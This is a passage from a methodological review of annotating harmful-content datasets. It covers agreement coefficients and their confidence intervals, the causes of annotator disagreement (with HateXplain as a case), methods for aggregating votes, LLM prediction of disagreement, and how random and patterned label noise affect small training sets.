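Later projects have mostly achieved higher agreement than the survey, but by less than their extra effort might suggest. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, labelled German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants. The table compares their results with those of Ross and colleagues and the 2026 audit of Twitter.

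| Source | Task | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Hate speech or not | Six researchers | alpha 0.38 |
| Ross and colleagues | Hate speech, ban, offensiveness | 56 survey participants | alpha 0.18–0.29 |
| Hakimi and colleagues, first pilot | Anti-immigrant or not, one question | Ten crowdworkers | Fleiss's kappa 0.175 |
| Hakimi and colleagues, later rounds | Anti-immigrant or not, two questions | Six screened crowdworkers | alpha 0.49, then 0.43 |
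| Tonneau and colleagues | Hateful, offensive or neutral | Three per tweet | Fleiss's kappa 0.50 |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Violent or non-violent hate | Two per hateful tweet | Cohen's kappa 0.67 on average |

These figures come from different coefficients, tasks and base rates, so small differences between them are not meaningful. Larger differences can be informative when the annotators and posts are similar. In the audit, agreement averaged 0.71 for adult content and 0.25 for scams. Scams are apparently even harder to recognise from a tweet than hate is.

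In Hakimi and colleagues' first pilot, annotators decided whether a comment was anti-immigrant. Alpha was only 0.175, and annotators drew the line between criticising a policy and hostility to a group inconsistently. The later rounds split the decision into two questions: whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrays immigrants negatively. Alpha was 0.57 to 0.59 for the first question but 0.43 to 0.49 for the second, so most of the difficulty lies in judging hostility. Splitting the decision probably helped, but it cannot explain the whole rise in alpha. The later rounds also used newly recruited annotators, and the researchers had dropped one of them for agreeing poorly with the others, which raises alpha automatically.

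Some published scores are much higher. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) mentions a kappa of 0.982 in one earlier dataset. A score that high is a reason to check whether the posts were unusually clear and whether the annotators worked independently. The same paper notes that many hate speech studies report no agreement score.

Independence matters because annotators who talk to each other can reach agreement that no other team would reproduce from the written guidelines. Chakravarthi, Priyadharshini and colleagues (2021), in *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments*, settled the final labels in guided meetings instead of by majority vote. This may produce better labels, but only votes cast before such a meeting can be used to measure reliability. Discussion during training causes a milder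 form of the same problem. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, pairs of annotators discussed their disagreements between batches, and their raw agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round. They may have learned to apply the guidelines better, or they may have developed habits that aren't in the guidelines. Raw agreement also can't show whether they improved on the few hateful posts.

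### What a single coefficient leaves out

Annotators tend to disagree more about the posts that matter most. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports an average disagreement score of 0.50 for posts that a majority of expert annotators labelled hateful and 0.13 for the rest. *Explaining Matters* (Khan, Jhumka and Pergola, 2025) breaks down agreement by subtype in the test set of EDOS, a dataset of online sexism. Annotators agreed completely on 33% of the posts with casual gendered slurs and insults, but on only 7.6% of those with gender stereotypes and none of the 16 threats of harm. They had 11 subtypes to choose from, so some of this disagreement is about the kind of sexism and doesn't necessarily mean that anyone considered the threats harmless.

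Two groups of posts can also have nearly the same coefficient for different reasons. In Hakimi and colleagues' data, alpha was 0.50 for comments supporting the far-right party AfD and 0.51 for comments about migration policy, but raw agreement was 95% for the AfD comments and 73% for the policy comments. Each annotator marked between 2% and 8% of the AfD comments as anti-immigrant, so a few disagreements were enough to lower alpha. Annotators disagreed more often on the policy comments, and the share they marked as anti-immigrant ranged from 31% to 71%.

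Differences between annotators are just as large. Kappa for pairs of annotators in the same study ranged from 0.22 to 0.74. One annotator labelled 37% of the comments in the main round as anti-immigrant, while three others labelled 16% or 17%. This annotator applied the label to 65% of comments on welfare and economic competition, against 18% to 33% for the other five, but was in line with them on AfD comments. Each of the 3,800 comments in the training set had only one annotator, so the label of a comment about welfare depended heavily on who received it.

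An annotator may also disagree with their own earlier vote. To measure this, a researcher can slip old posts into a later batch and calculate kappa between the same person's two votes. McHugh's guide to kappa for medical researchers cites a study of bone density X-rays in which this self-agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.90. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* reports that no hate speech study was known to have checked it by 2021. Without such a check, a team can't tell whether two annotators hold different views or are both inconsistent, and a clearer definition would help only if they hold different views.

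A related check is to repeat the whole annotation with a new group of annotators. *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) proposes a version of kappa that compares only pairs of labels from different rounds. If agreement between rounds is much lower than agreement within each round, the labels depend on which group assigned them.

### How many posts need a second label

Annotation projects often have only a few hundred posts labelled twice, which can leave kappa very uncertain. McHugh gives a simple formula for kappa's standard error, the square root of p_o(1 − p_o) / (n(1 − p_e)²), where *n* is the number of posts. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of kappa. In McHugh's example, with 222 items and 94% raw agreement, kappa is 0.85 and the interval runs from 0.78 to 0.92.

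The interval is much wider when one class is rare. For the balanced collection of 100 posts above, it runs from 0.68 to 0.92. For the skewed collection, it runs from 0.12 to 0.77, because at least one annotator saw bullying in only 15 posts. With the same proportions, it would narrow to 0.26 to 0.63 with 300 posts and 0.34 to 0.55 with 1,000. The formula is approximate. For alpha, researchers usually use bootstrapping, which resamples the data thousands of times, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

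In a health research paper, *Development, inter-rater reliability and feasibility of a checklist to assess implementation*, two raters applied a checklist to 27 reviews and agreed on 89% of the reviews for each of two items. Kappa was 0.85 for one item, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.00, but 0.46 for the other, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.89. The second interval is wide enough to include both near-chance and very strong agreement.

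Krippendorff, as Artstein and Poesio summarise him, advises that each class be common enough in the sample to produce at least five agreements by chance. If a class makes up 10% of the votes, two annotators will agree on it by chance for 1% of posts, so the sample needs 500 posts. If it makes up 1% of the votes, the sample needs 50,000. Few projects could label that many posts twice, so researchers often add likely harmful posts to the sample. The resulting kappa is more precise, but it applies to a collection with a different base rate.

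### Testing the conventional cut-offs

Many papers compare their kappa with a fixed scale. Landis and Koch, whose 1977 scale is the best known, call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". McHugh, whose scale is stricter, calls 0.40 to 0.59 "weak". A medical study, *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, used both scales. The audit's kappa of 0.50 is therefore moderate or weak, depending on the scale, and by Krippendorff's standard it is too low even for tentative conclusions.

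None of these limits comes from a test of what happens above and below it. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art", and note that Krippendorff originally proposed the limit of 0.67 very cautiously. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for classroom research, cites recommended minimums from 0.4 to 0.8 and suggests choosing according to the task. According to the manual, high limits are more suitable when definitions leave little to judgement and mistakes do serious harm. This advice is hard to apply to harmful-content labels, because mistakes can be serious but the definitions leave much to judgement.

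Fixed limits also don't account for the base rate. The two invented annotators, whose judgement is equally good in every collection, would pass the 0.67 limit at a base rate of 10% and fail it badly at 1%. Kappa cannot be converted into a share of correct labels either. At a base rate of 1%, the invented annotators have a kappa of 0.27 and still label 98% of all posts correctly, although McHugh suggests that about half the data may be incorrect when kappa is below 0.60. The annotators' labels are unreliable only for the posts they flag, most of which are harmless.

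Majority labels can also be usable when individual annotators agree poorly. Hakimi and colleagues had an independent expert relabel 120 comments without seeing the crowd's votes. Kappa was 0.73 between the expert and the crowd's majority label, but averaged 0.47 between pairs of crowdworkers. The expert agreed with 96.3% of the unanimous labels and 71.8% of the split ones. With 120 comments, the interval around 0.73 runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.86, so the majority labels are clearly better than single votes but may still fall below Krippendorff's minimum. Only the development and test data have majority labels, because the human-labelled training comments had one vote each.

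Even a very reliable estimate of kappa would not show whether a dataset is good enough to train a classifier. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which agreement coefficients were poor predictors of how well machine learning worked. A lot of disagreement did little damage to the models if it was random, but much less could cause errors if it followed a pattern that the models could learn.

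## Why annotators disagree and what is done with their votes

An agreement coefficient shows how much annotators disagree, but not why. Annotators of harmful content disagree for four main reasons. An annotator may slip, for example by misreading a post or clicking the wrong button. The guidelines may not cover the case. The post may lack context needed to understand it. Or the annotators may understand both the post and the guidelines but have different views on what is hateful. Only slips are always label noise. A second vote can correct a slip, but it can't supply missing context or settle a difference in values.

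Researchers classify the causes slightly differently. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), for instance, has a category for true randomness. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, a 2023 study by Sandri and colleagues used nearly the same four causes as above and found that differing views were the main cause of disagreement in offensive language detection.

### Evidence for the four causes

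Annotators can identify slips by reviewing their disagreements, as they did for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context. They had initially chosen identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked different but compatible answers, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Slips account for only part of this increase. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations, which the annotators usually accepted as valid. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) adds indirect evidence that slips are not the main cause of disagreement. Posts with low agreement still helped to train offensive language classifiers, which would be hard to explain if the votes on them were random.

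The best evidence on guidelines comes from an experiment by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
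| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech, short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria for hate speech, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

A short definition worked no better than asking for personal opinions, much as in Ross and colleagues' survey. The first two groups also disagreed about largely the same posts, which suggests that annotators with only a definition fell back on their own views. Detailed guidelines eliminated most of the disagreement, but some of it may not have been confusion, because guidelines can also lead people to set aside views they still hold.

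Missing context often results from how researchers build datasets, which rarely show annotators the conversation or identify the author. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, an insult that members of the targeted group use among themselves. Whether a post containing one is hate speech depends on who wrote it, so annotators who see only the text have to guess and may guess differently.

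*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined how annotators' values relate to their ratings. In its first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then answered questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing or slurs. In one, the writer asked why there is no white history month. The more strongly participants endorsed racist beliefs, the less racist they found these five posts (correlation −0.57). The racism ratings also correlated with belief that hate speech does harm (0.53) and with conservative politics (−0.44).

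Annotators' identity affected their ratings less than their beliefs did. On average, Black participants rated the five posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants rated them 3.59, and their ratings of racism did not differ significantly. Conservative annotators were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic, even when the content was harmless.

A correlation of −0.57 means that the belief scale accounts for about a third of the variation in participants' average ratings. That is a lot for one questionnaire, but averaging over five posts removes much of the randomness in single votes. In a second study, closer to ordinary dataset building, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six people per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again tended to give lower ratings, but fewer of the other associations were statistically clear. Participants in both studies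 were asked for their personal perceptions, so the results don't show how much beliefs would matter under guidelines as detailed as those in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

### Error and judgement in HateXplain

In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network, using a list of terms. They tried out 621 crowdworkers on 20 posts each and kept 253. Three of these labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, using definitions and examples. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.46. If the majority considered a post hateful or offensive, annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label. Each post was assigned the majority label, but all three annotators chose different labels for 919 posts, which Mathew and colleagues excluded from their analysis.

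*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, June 2026) re-examines the individual votes. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts and on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of those 950 (42.6%), all three annotators considered the post harmful and disagreed only about whether it was hateful or offensive. Disagreement was most common on posts with an offensive majority (67.9%), followed by those with a hateful majority (50.5%) and a normal majority (35.5%). Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that annotators have different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

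The two-way splits are moderately concentrated at the boundary between "hateful" and "offensive". An even spread across the three class boundaries would put a third of them there. At least one annotator considered each of the other 545 posts normal. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether a post was harmful at all, and merging "hateful" and "offensive" into a single class would not remove it.

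To test whether the boundary cases were mistakes, Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words that annotators had highlighted. For each pair of annotators, they calculated overlap by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. Among pairs who had chosen different labels, 58.2% had an overlap above 0.5, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who had chosen different labels and 0.57 for pairs who had chosen the same label. Annotators who disagreed had apparently judged the same words differently.

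This is decent evidence against careless reading, but it can't rule out a misunderstanding of the definitions. Mathew and colleagues also note that they could not always get the original annotator to do the highlighting, so some highlights may come from someone who hadn't cast the vote. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three votes per post are too few to distinguish different thresholds from mistakes.

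Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on HateXplain, and its output differed from the dataset's label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience of hate speech detection reviewed these posts and considered 335 of the labels problematic. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, and that label is hard to defend under any of the usual definitions. Other posts were labelled "hate speech" but had no clear target.

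If all 335 labels are wrong, at least 17% of the test set is mislabelled, since the reviewers checked only posts where the classifier and the label differed. That selection also makes the result less certain, because nobody knows how many labels the reviewers would have rejected in a comparison sample of posts where the two matched. Excluding the 335 posts raised the classifier's macro F1 from 0.68 to 0.80, but removing only posts that count as errors will raise any classifier's score.

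The two studies partly describe the same posts. The reviewers listed inconsistent use of "hateful" and "offensive" as a problem, which Muhumuza and colleagues attribute to different thresholds. Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their cases may be legitimate disagreement. Muhumuza and colleagues found that about two-thirds of a similar classifier's errors were on posts with split votes. HateXplain probably contains substantial numbers of both plain mistakes and real differences in judgement, but the existing votes don't show the proportions.

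### One policy or many views

Whether a differing vote is a mistake also depends on what the annotators were supposed to do. Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive guidelines, which specify one view of what counts as hateful for annotators to apply, from descriptive guidelines, under which annotators give their own views, as in a survey. Under prescriptive guidelines, disagreement means that somebody made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap. Under descriptive guidelines, it may be what the researchers want to measure, and low agreement is not a measure of data quality. Röttger and colleagues mainly criticise most datasets for following neither approach. The labels in these datasets mix a partly specified policy with the annotators' own opinions, so they represent neither one standard nor a range of views.

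One argument for prescriptive guidelines is that a platform must either remove a post or leave it up, and should make the same decision for two people who post the same sentence. This requires a single rule, even if reasonable people would prefer different ones. People can also criticise a written rule, which they can't do with crowdworkers' unrecorded opinions. A written rule also makes disagreement useful for quality control, because each split vote may reveal a mistake or an unclear instruction. However, the rules can get very long. Röttger and colleagues mention 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021.

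The argument for keeping individual votes is that a majority label can erase the judgement of the people best placed to recognise an attack. In Sap and colleagues' first study, 13% of participants were Black. If a dataset drew three annotators at random from such a pool for each post, at least two of them would be Black for only about 5% of posts. On the other 95%, Black annotators could not outvote the rest, and collecting more posts would not help. Classifiers can also inherit the dominant view. Sap and colleagues found that, for anti-Black posts, scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, matched the ratings of annotators with more racist beliefs better than those of annotators with less racist beliefs. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 78 report nothing about their annotators' demographics, so nobody can check whose judgement prevailed in them.

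These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a platform needs one answer when it acts on a post, but not necessarily when it collects the votes. It could keep every vote, estimate how the targeted group would judge a new post, and then apply a fixed rule to that estimate. But this is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative range of views requires dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post, and Sap and colleagues could recruit 641 annotators only because they used 15 posts. Recruiting from targeted groups also exposes more of their members to abuse. Three votes per post are too few for a useful survey of opinion, so detailed prescriptive guidelines are usually the more realistic choice for a small dataset. Members of the targeted groups should then help to write the guidelines, because the annotators' votes won't correct any that overlook their experience.

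### Turning votes into training labels

The simplest way to combine annotators' votes is to take the majority. Of the datasets in Wang and colleagues' review, 48 use a simple majority, 27 bring in additional annotators, eight settle disagreements in meetings, and nine discard the disputed posts.

Majority vote works well if there is one right answer and annotators' mistakes are independent. Three annotators who are each right 80% of the time then produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. But if two of the three share a misunderstanding or a prejudice, the majority label reproduces it. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran also point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) that two posts with similar content can end up with opposite labels simply because different people voted on them.

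Majority vote also treats all annotators as equally reliable. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each one is:

1. Start with the share of votes for each class as a provisional probability that the post belongs to it.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate each annotator's error rates, such as how often they miss a harmful post and how often they flag a harmless one.
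3. Recalculate each post's probabilities, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose that 30% of posts are harmful. Annotator A flags 90% of harmful posts and 5% of harmless ones, while B and C each flag 60% of harmful posts and 20% of harmless ones. If only A flags a post, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144, for a harmful post and 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.032, for a harmless one. Given the base rate, the post has a 66% probability of being harmful, so A's vote outweighs the other two.

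The method assumes that every post has a true class and that annotators make mistakes independently. If most annotators overlook a certain kind of prejudice, it will treat the few who notice it as unreliable and give their votes even less weight than majority vote does. It also needs many votes from each annotator. At a base rate of 10%, an annotator who labels 50 posts sees about five harmful ones. If they recognise 80% of harmful posts, an estimate of their recognition rate from those five has a standard error of 18 percentage points. With 100 harmful posts the standard error falls to 4 points, but each annotator would have to label about 1,000 posts.

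With soft labels, if two annotators choose "hateful" and one chooses "offensive", the training target is 0.67 and 0.33. Models are commonly trained on such targets by minimising the sum over all classes of p × log(p / q), where *p* is the share of votes and *q* is the model's probability. A model that predicts 0.67 and 0.33 has a loss of zero, and one that predicts 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.40. If the target is the majority label instead, the losses are 0.41 and 0.05, so training encourages the model to be confident even though the annotators disagreed.

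Researchers don't need to know who cast each vote to use soft labels, but a few votes give only a rough estimate of opinion. If 30% of all potential annotators would call a post hateful, three votes will all be "not hateful" 34% of the time and will produce a majority for "hateful" 22% of the time. For a post that divides opinion evenly, it takes 25 votes to reduce the standard error to 10 percentage points.

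A fourth approach, which Davani and colleagues proposed for subjective tasks, is to train a model with a separate output for each annotator. All the outputs share one language model, and each post trains only the outputs of the people who labelled it. For a new post, the model predicts every annotator's vote, and the user can average the predictions or examine how they differ. In principle, each post needs only one vote, but every annotator has to label enough posts for the model to learn how they vote.

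| Method | Votes per post | Posts per annotator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Usually three or more | No minimum | One class |
| Dawid and Skene | Preferably three or more | Enough for dozens of each class | Probabilities and error rates |
| Soft labels | About 25 for a precise share | No minimum | Share of votes |
| Output per annotator | One in principle | Probably hundreds | A predicted vote for each person |

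Small datasets rarely have enough votes for the last three methods. Suppose 2,000 posts get three votes each and 10% of them are harmful. If 100 crowdworkers share the 6,000 votes equally, each sees about six harmful posts, far too few to estimate error rates or learn personal habits. Four annotators would see 150 harmful posts each, but the labels would then reflect only four people's judgments. With 25 votes per post, the soft labels would be precise, but the same 6,000 votes would cover only 240 posts, 24 of them harmful.

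### What models learn from individual votes

Muhumuza and colleagues trained three BERT classifiers on HateXplain, one on majority labels, one on soft labels and one with a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. They describe all three as interventions, though the first is the standard method.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Output per annotator |
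|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, all split posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, hateful/offensive splits | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy, split posts with an offensive majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive splits | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

None of the three classifiers did well overall on posts that split the annotators, although they matched the majority on 73% to 76% of the split posts that most annotators had labelled hateful. Across all split posts, the classifier trained on majority labels agreed with the majority on 58%, with the dissenting annotator on 29% and with neither on the other 13%.

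Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can recover what majority voting discards, and that the problem has to be fixed during annotation. They suggest replacing the three classes with a graded scale of harm. A graded scale may not be enough, since agreement was also very low on the six-point scale in Ross and colleagues' survey.

Their test also puts the alternatives at a disadvantage, because it measures accuracy against the majority label and gives a model no credit for predicting the dissenting vote or the correct split. On posts where the three annotators split, one of them picked at random would match the majority only 67% of the time. The third model also averages its outputs for all 106 annotators, which merges their views again, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the results show that soft labels from three votes barely help, and that separate outputs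 for each annotator make a model less confident when it is wrong. A platform could use that lower confidence to send disputed posts to a human moderator.

Other studies have had better results. Davani and colleagues' model matched or outperformed the baselines on seven subjective tasks, and its uncertainty tracked human disagreement more closely. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that grouping annotators who tend to agree works better than majority vote or a separate model for each annotator. Grouping also pools votes, which helps when each annotator has labelled few posts.

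*AnnoBERT* (Yin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) used a related method, summarising each annotator's voting history in ten numbers and giving these to the classifier along with the post. On 6,124 Reddit posts, of which 512 were misogynistic, macro F1 rose from 66.3 to 69.3. On disputed posts it rose from 53.3 to 58.4, but the test set contained only 170 of these and the scores varied a lot between runs. The dataset had just six annotators and three votes per post, so each annotator labelled about 3,000 posts on average. AnnoBERT also uses information about who labelled each test post, which doesn't exist for a new post on a platform.

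Annotators disagreed on all of the roughly 100 misogynistic posts in that test set. Discarding disputed posts, as was done for nine of the datasets in Wang and colleagues' review, would have removed the entire harmful class.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 15 teams predicted either the distribution of votes or each annotator's vote. The 2023 edition included hate speech, but the 2025 datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and logical inference. The winning system gave a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels. These examples improved its predictions a lot, whereas demographic information about the annotators made almost no difference.

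Individual votes seem harder to predict when there are many annotators. The irony dataset had 506, with an average of 186 votes each. The winning system got 28.9% of individual votes wrong, compared with 31.6% for always predicting the most frequent label, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. On the inference dataset, which had four annotators, the best system reduced errors from 34.5% to 12.4%, though it could also use the annotators' written explanations. All the annotators in the test sets had appeared in training, so the competition didn't test predictions for new annotators.

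### Predicting disagreement without collecting votes

A language model that could predict how people would vote might make some of this annotation unnecessary. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 combinations of models and prompting methods on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. In the main comparisons, the models estimated what share of annotators would choose a label.

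Reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers, did worse than ordinary chat models on the posts that divided people most, winning only 18% of the comparisons. Asking a chat model to reason step by step before answering usually helped, so reasoning was probably not the problem. Ni and colleagues examined a sample of answers and found that those from reasoning models mostly relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while those from chat models took people's different backgrounds into account. The models date from around the start of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

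For hate speech, the difference was small and depended on the posts. On a random sample from the Gab Hate Corpus, the reasoning models' estimates were off by an average of 17.7 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for chat models that reasoned step by step. On the most divisive posts, the reasoning models did worse, at 22.2 points compared with 20.7. Even the best prompted model was off by 17.0 points on those posts. By design, between a third and a half of annotators had voted against the majority on each of them, so always answering 50% would never have been off by more than 16.7 points.

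Ni and colleagues also fine-tuned two smaller models on the annotators' votes. On the random hate speech sample, the better of the two was off by 11.5 points, compared with 13.5 for the best prompted model. On divisive posts, both fine-tuned models did worse than the best prompted models. Fine-tuning required thousands of posts with several votes each, more than most small datasets contain.

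## How wrong labels reduce what a small training set can teach

Some disagreement between annotators is legitimate, but the rest produces labels that are wrong by the dataset's own standard. Random errors have much the same effect as shrinking the training set. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because a classifier can learn the pattern.

### Random errors and sample size

In the simplest model of label noise, each correct label is flipped independently with probability *e*, whatever the example contains. Angluin and Laird (1988) used this model in *Learning From Noisy Examples* and proved that if *e* is below 0.5, a learner with enough examples can still find a nearly correct rule by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

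Suppose a rule is wrong on a share *d* of posts, and a share *e* of labels are wrong. The rule disagrees with a label when exactly one of them is wrong, so its rate of disagreement is d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e, which simplifies to e + d(1 − 2e). If 20% of labels are wrong, a rule that is wrong on 10% of posts disagrees with 26% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on 20% of posts disagrees with 32%. The better rule still disagrees with fewer labels, but the gap between the two rules shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6.

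A smaller lead takes more examples to detect. Random variation in a measured percentage falls with the square root of the number of examples, so a lead that is 1 − 2e times as large needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many. Angluin and Laird's bound on the number of examples grows by the same factor. At e = 0.2 the factor is 1/0.36, or about 2.8, so 1,000 noisy labels carry about as much information as 360 clean ones.

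This is only a rule of thumb, because the theorem covers the worst case and a particular dataset may need far fewer examples than the bound. But a tighter proof would not remove the factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives bounds for clean and noisy labels that differ only by this factor, and *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) shows that even a learner with a quantum computer could not avoid it in general.

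### Estimating the error rate from kappa

We don't know *e* for a real dataset, but we can estimate it roughly from kappa. Suppose half the posts are harmful and two annotators each make random errors at rate *e*, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so observed agreement is (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e + 2e². Each labels half the posts harmful, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.5 − 2e + 2e²) / 0.5 = 1 − 4e + 4e² = (1 − 2e)².

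This is the same quantity as in the rule of thumb. Under these assumptions, a kappa of 0.36 means that 20% of each annotator's labels are wrong and that 1,000 labels from one annotator are worth about 360 clean ones. The last column of the table shows kappa when only 5% of posts are harmful.

| Error rate | Clean labels worth as much as 1,000 noisy ones | Kappa if 50% of posts are harmful | Kappa if 5% are harmful |
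|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 810 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 640 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 360 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 160 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Other assumptions besides balanced classes also fail in practice. Annotators can make the same errors, which raises kappa, and some of their disagreement isn't error, which lowers it. Errors also tend to concentrate on difficult posts. If annotators guess on a fifth of posts and label the rest correctly, 10% of their labels are wrong, but kappa is 0.80, for which the formula gives an error rate of only about 5%.

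Taken literally, the formula implies that Hakimi and colleagues' 3,800 single-vote training labels are worth about 1,800 clean ones, since kappa between pairs of annotators averaged 0.47. However, one annotator labelled far more comments anti-immigrant than most of the others did, so the errors were probably not random.

### Why rare classes suffer most

An error rate that sounds low can ruin the labels of a rare class. Take 10,000 posts, of which 5% are harmful, and suppose annotators mislabel 5% of the posts in each class:

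| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Harmless | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 950 | 9,050 | 10,000 |

Half of the 950 posts labelled harmful are harmless, whereas only 0.3% of the posts labelled harmless are harmful. If only 1% of posts were harmful, 84% of the "harmful" labels would be wrong. The same errors in a test set would make even a perfect classifier look poor.

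Almost all of this damage comes from annotators who flag harmless posts. Missing 25 harmful posts removes only 5% of the harmful examples, but the 475 false alarms make up half of the posts labelled harmful. Even if annotators wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless posts, about 9% of the "harmful" labels would be wrong. A team with little money can therefore gain a lot by rechecking only the 950 posts labelled harmful instead of all 10,000.

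Keyword searches raise the share of harmful posts, so they also reduce this contamination, which is a real advantage of a skewed collection.

### Errors that more data does not remove

Annotators often make one kind of mistake more than the other. Suppose they miss 40% of harmful posts but wrongly flag only 2% of harmless ones, and that 70% of posts with a certain wording are harmful. They will label 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 43%, of these posts harmful. A classifier that flags a post when its estimated probability of harm is above 50% will let all of them through. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of 43% more precise.

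In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues analysed this kind of noise, in which the error rate depends on the true class. It is fairly easy to correct if both error rates are known. In the example, a post that is equally likely to be harmful or harmless has a 31% chance of a "harmful" label, so lowering the classifier's threshold from 50% to 31% corrects for the noise. Diochnos (2026) notes in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that one of the two error rates can even exceed 50%, as long as they add up to less than 100%. Measuring the error rates is harder. Estimating a miss rate of 40% to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 harmful posts with trustworthy labels, which may be most of the harmful posts in a small dataset.

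Errors that depend on a post's content are harder to correct. An example from Angluin and Laird is easy to adapt to harmful posts. Suppose all the posts in a collection are harmful, and 10% of them are ironic. Annotators mislabel 60% of the ironic posts and 48% of the others. The correct rule, which flags everything, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that flags everything except ironic posts disagrees with only 47.2%, because most labels on ironic posts are wrong. A learner that minimises disagreement will therefore choose the wrong rule, and more reliably with more data. If most labels were right for every kind of post, the correct rule would still have the fewest disagreements.

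Wrong labels in harmful-content datasets have several likely sources. Sap and colleagues found that conservative annotators were more likely to rate harmless posts in African American English as toxic, and a classifier trained on such ratings could learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse. Sarcasm is another likely source. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, searched automatically for wrong labels in 49,123 Russian forum messages with five emotion classes. The sarcastic and neutral classes contained 58% of the suspected errors.

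Reclaimed slurs cause similar problems. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) counts 48.7% of the labels in one hate speech dataset as wrong, often because they didn't account for what the speaker meant or whether the speaker belonged to the targeted group. The count is based on the paper's own guidelines, so some of these labels may reflect different standards rather than errors.

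Khan and Misri (2026) compared random and patterned labelling errors in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They fine-tuned a language model with about 395 million weights on 2,818 messages, mostly support requests, and tested it on 1,065 others. Language models had written and labelled all the messages. With the original labels, accuracy was 86.9%. Khan and Misri then replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones.

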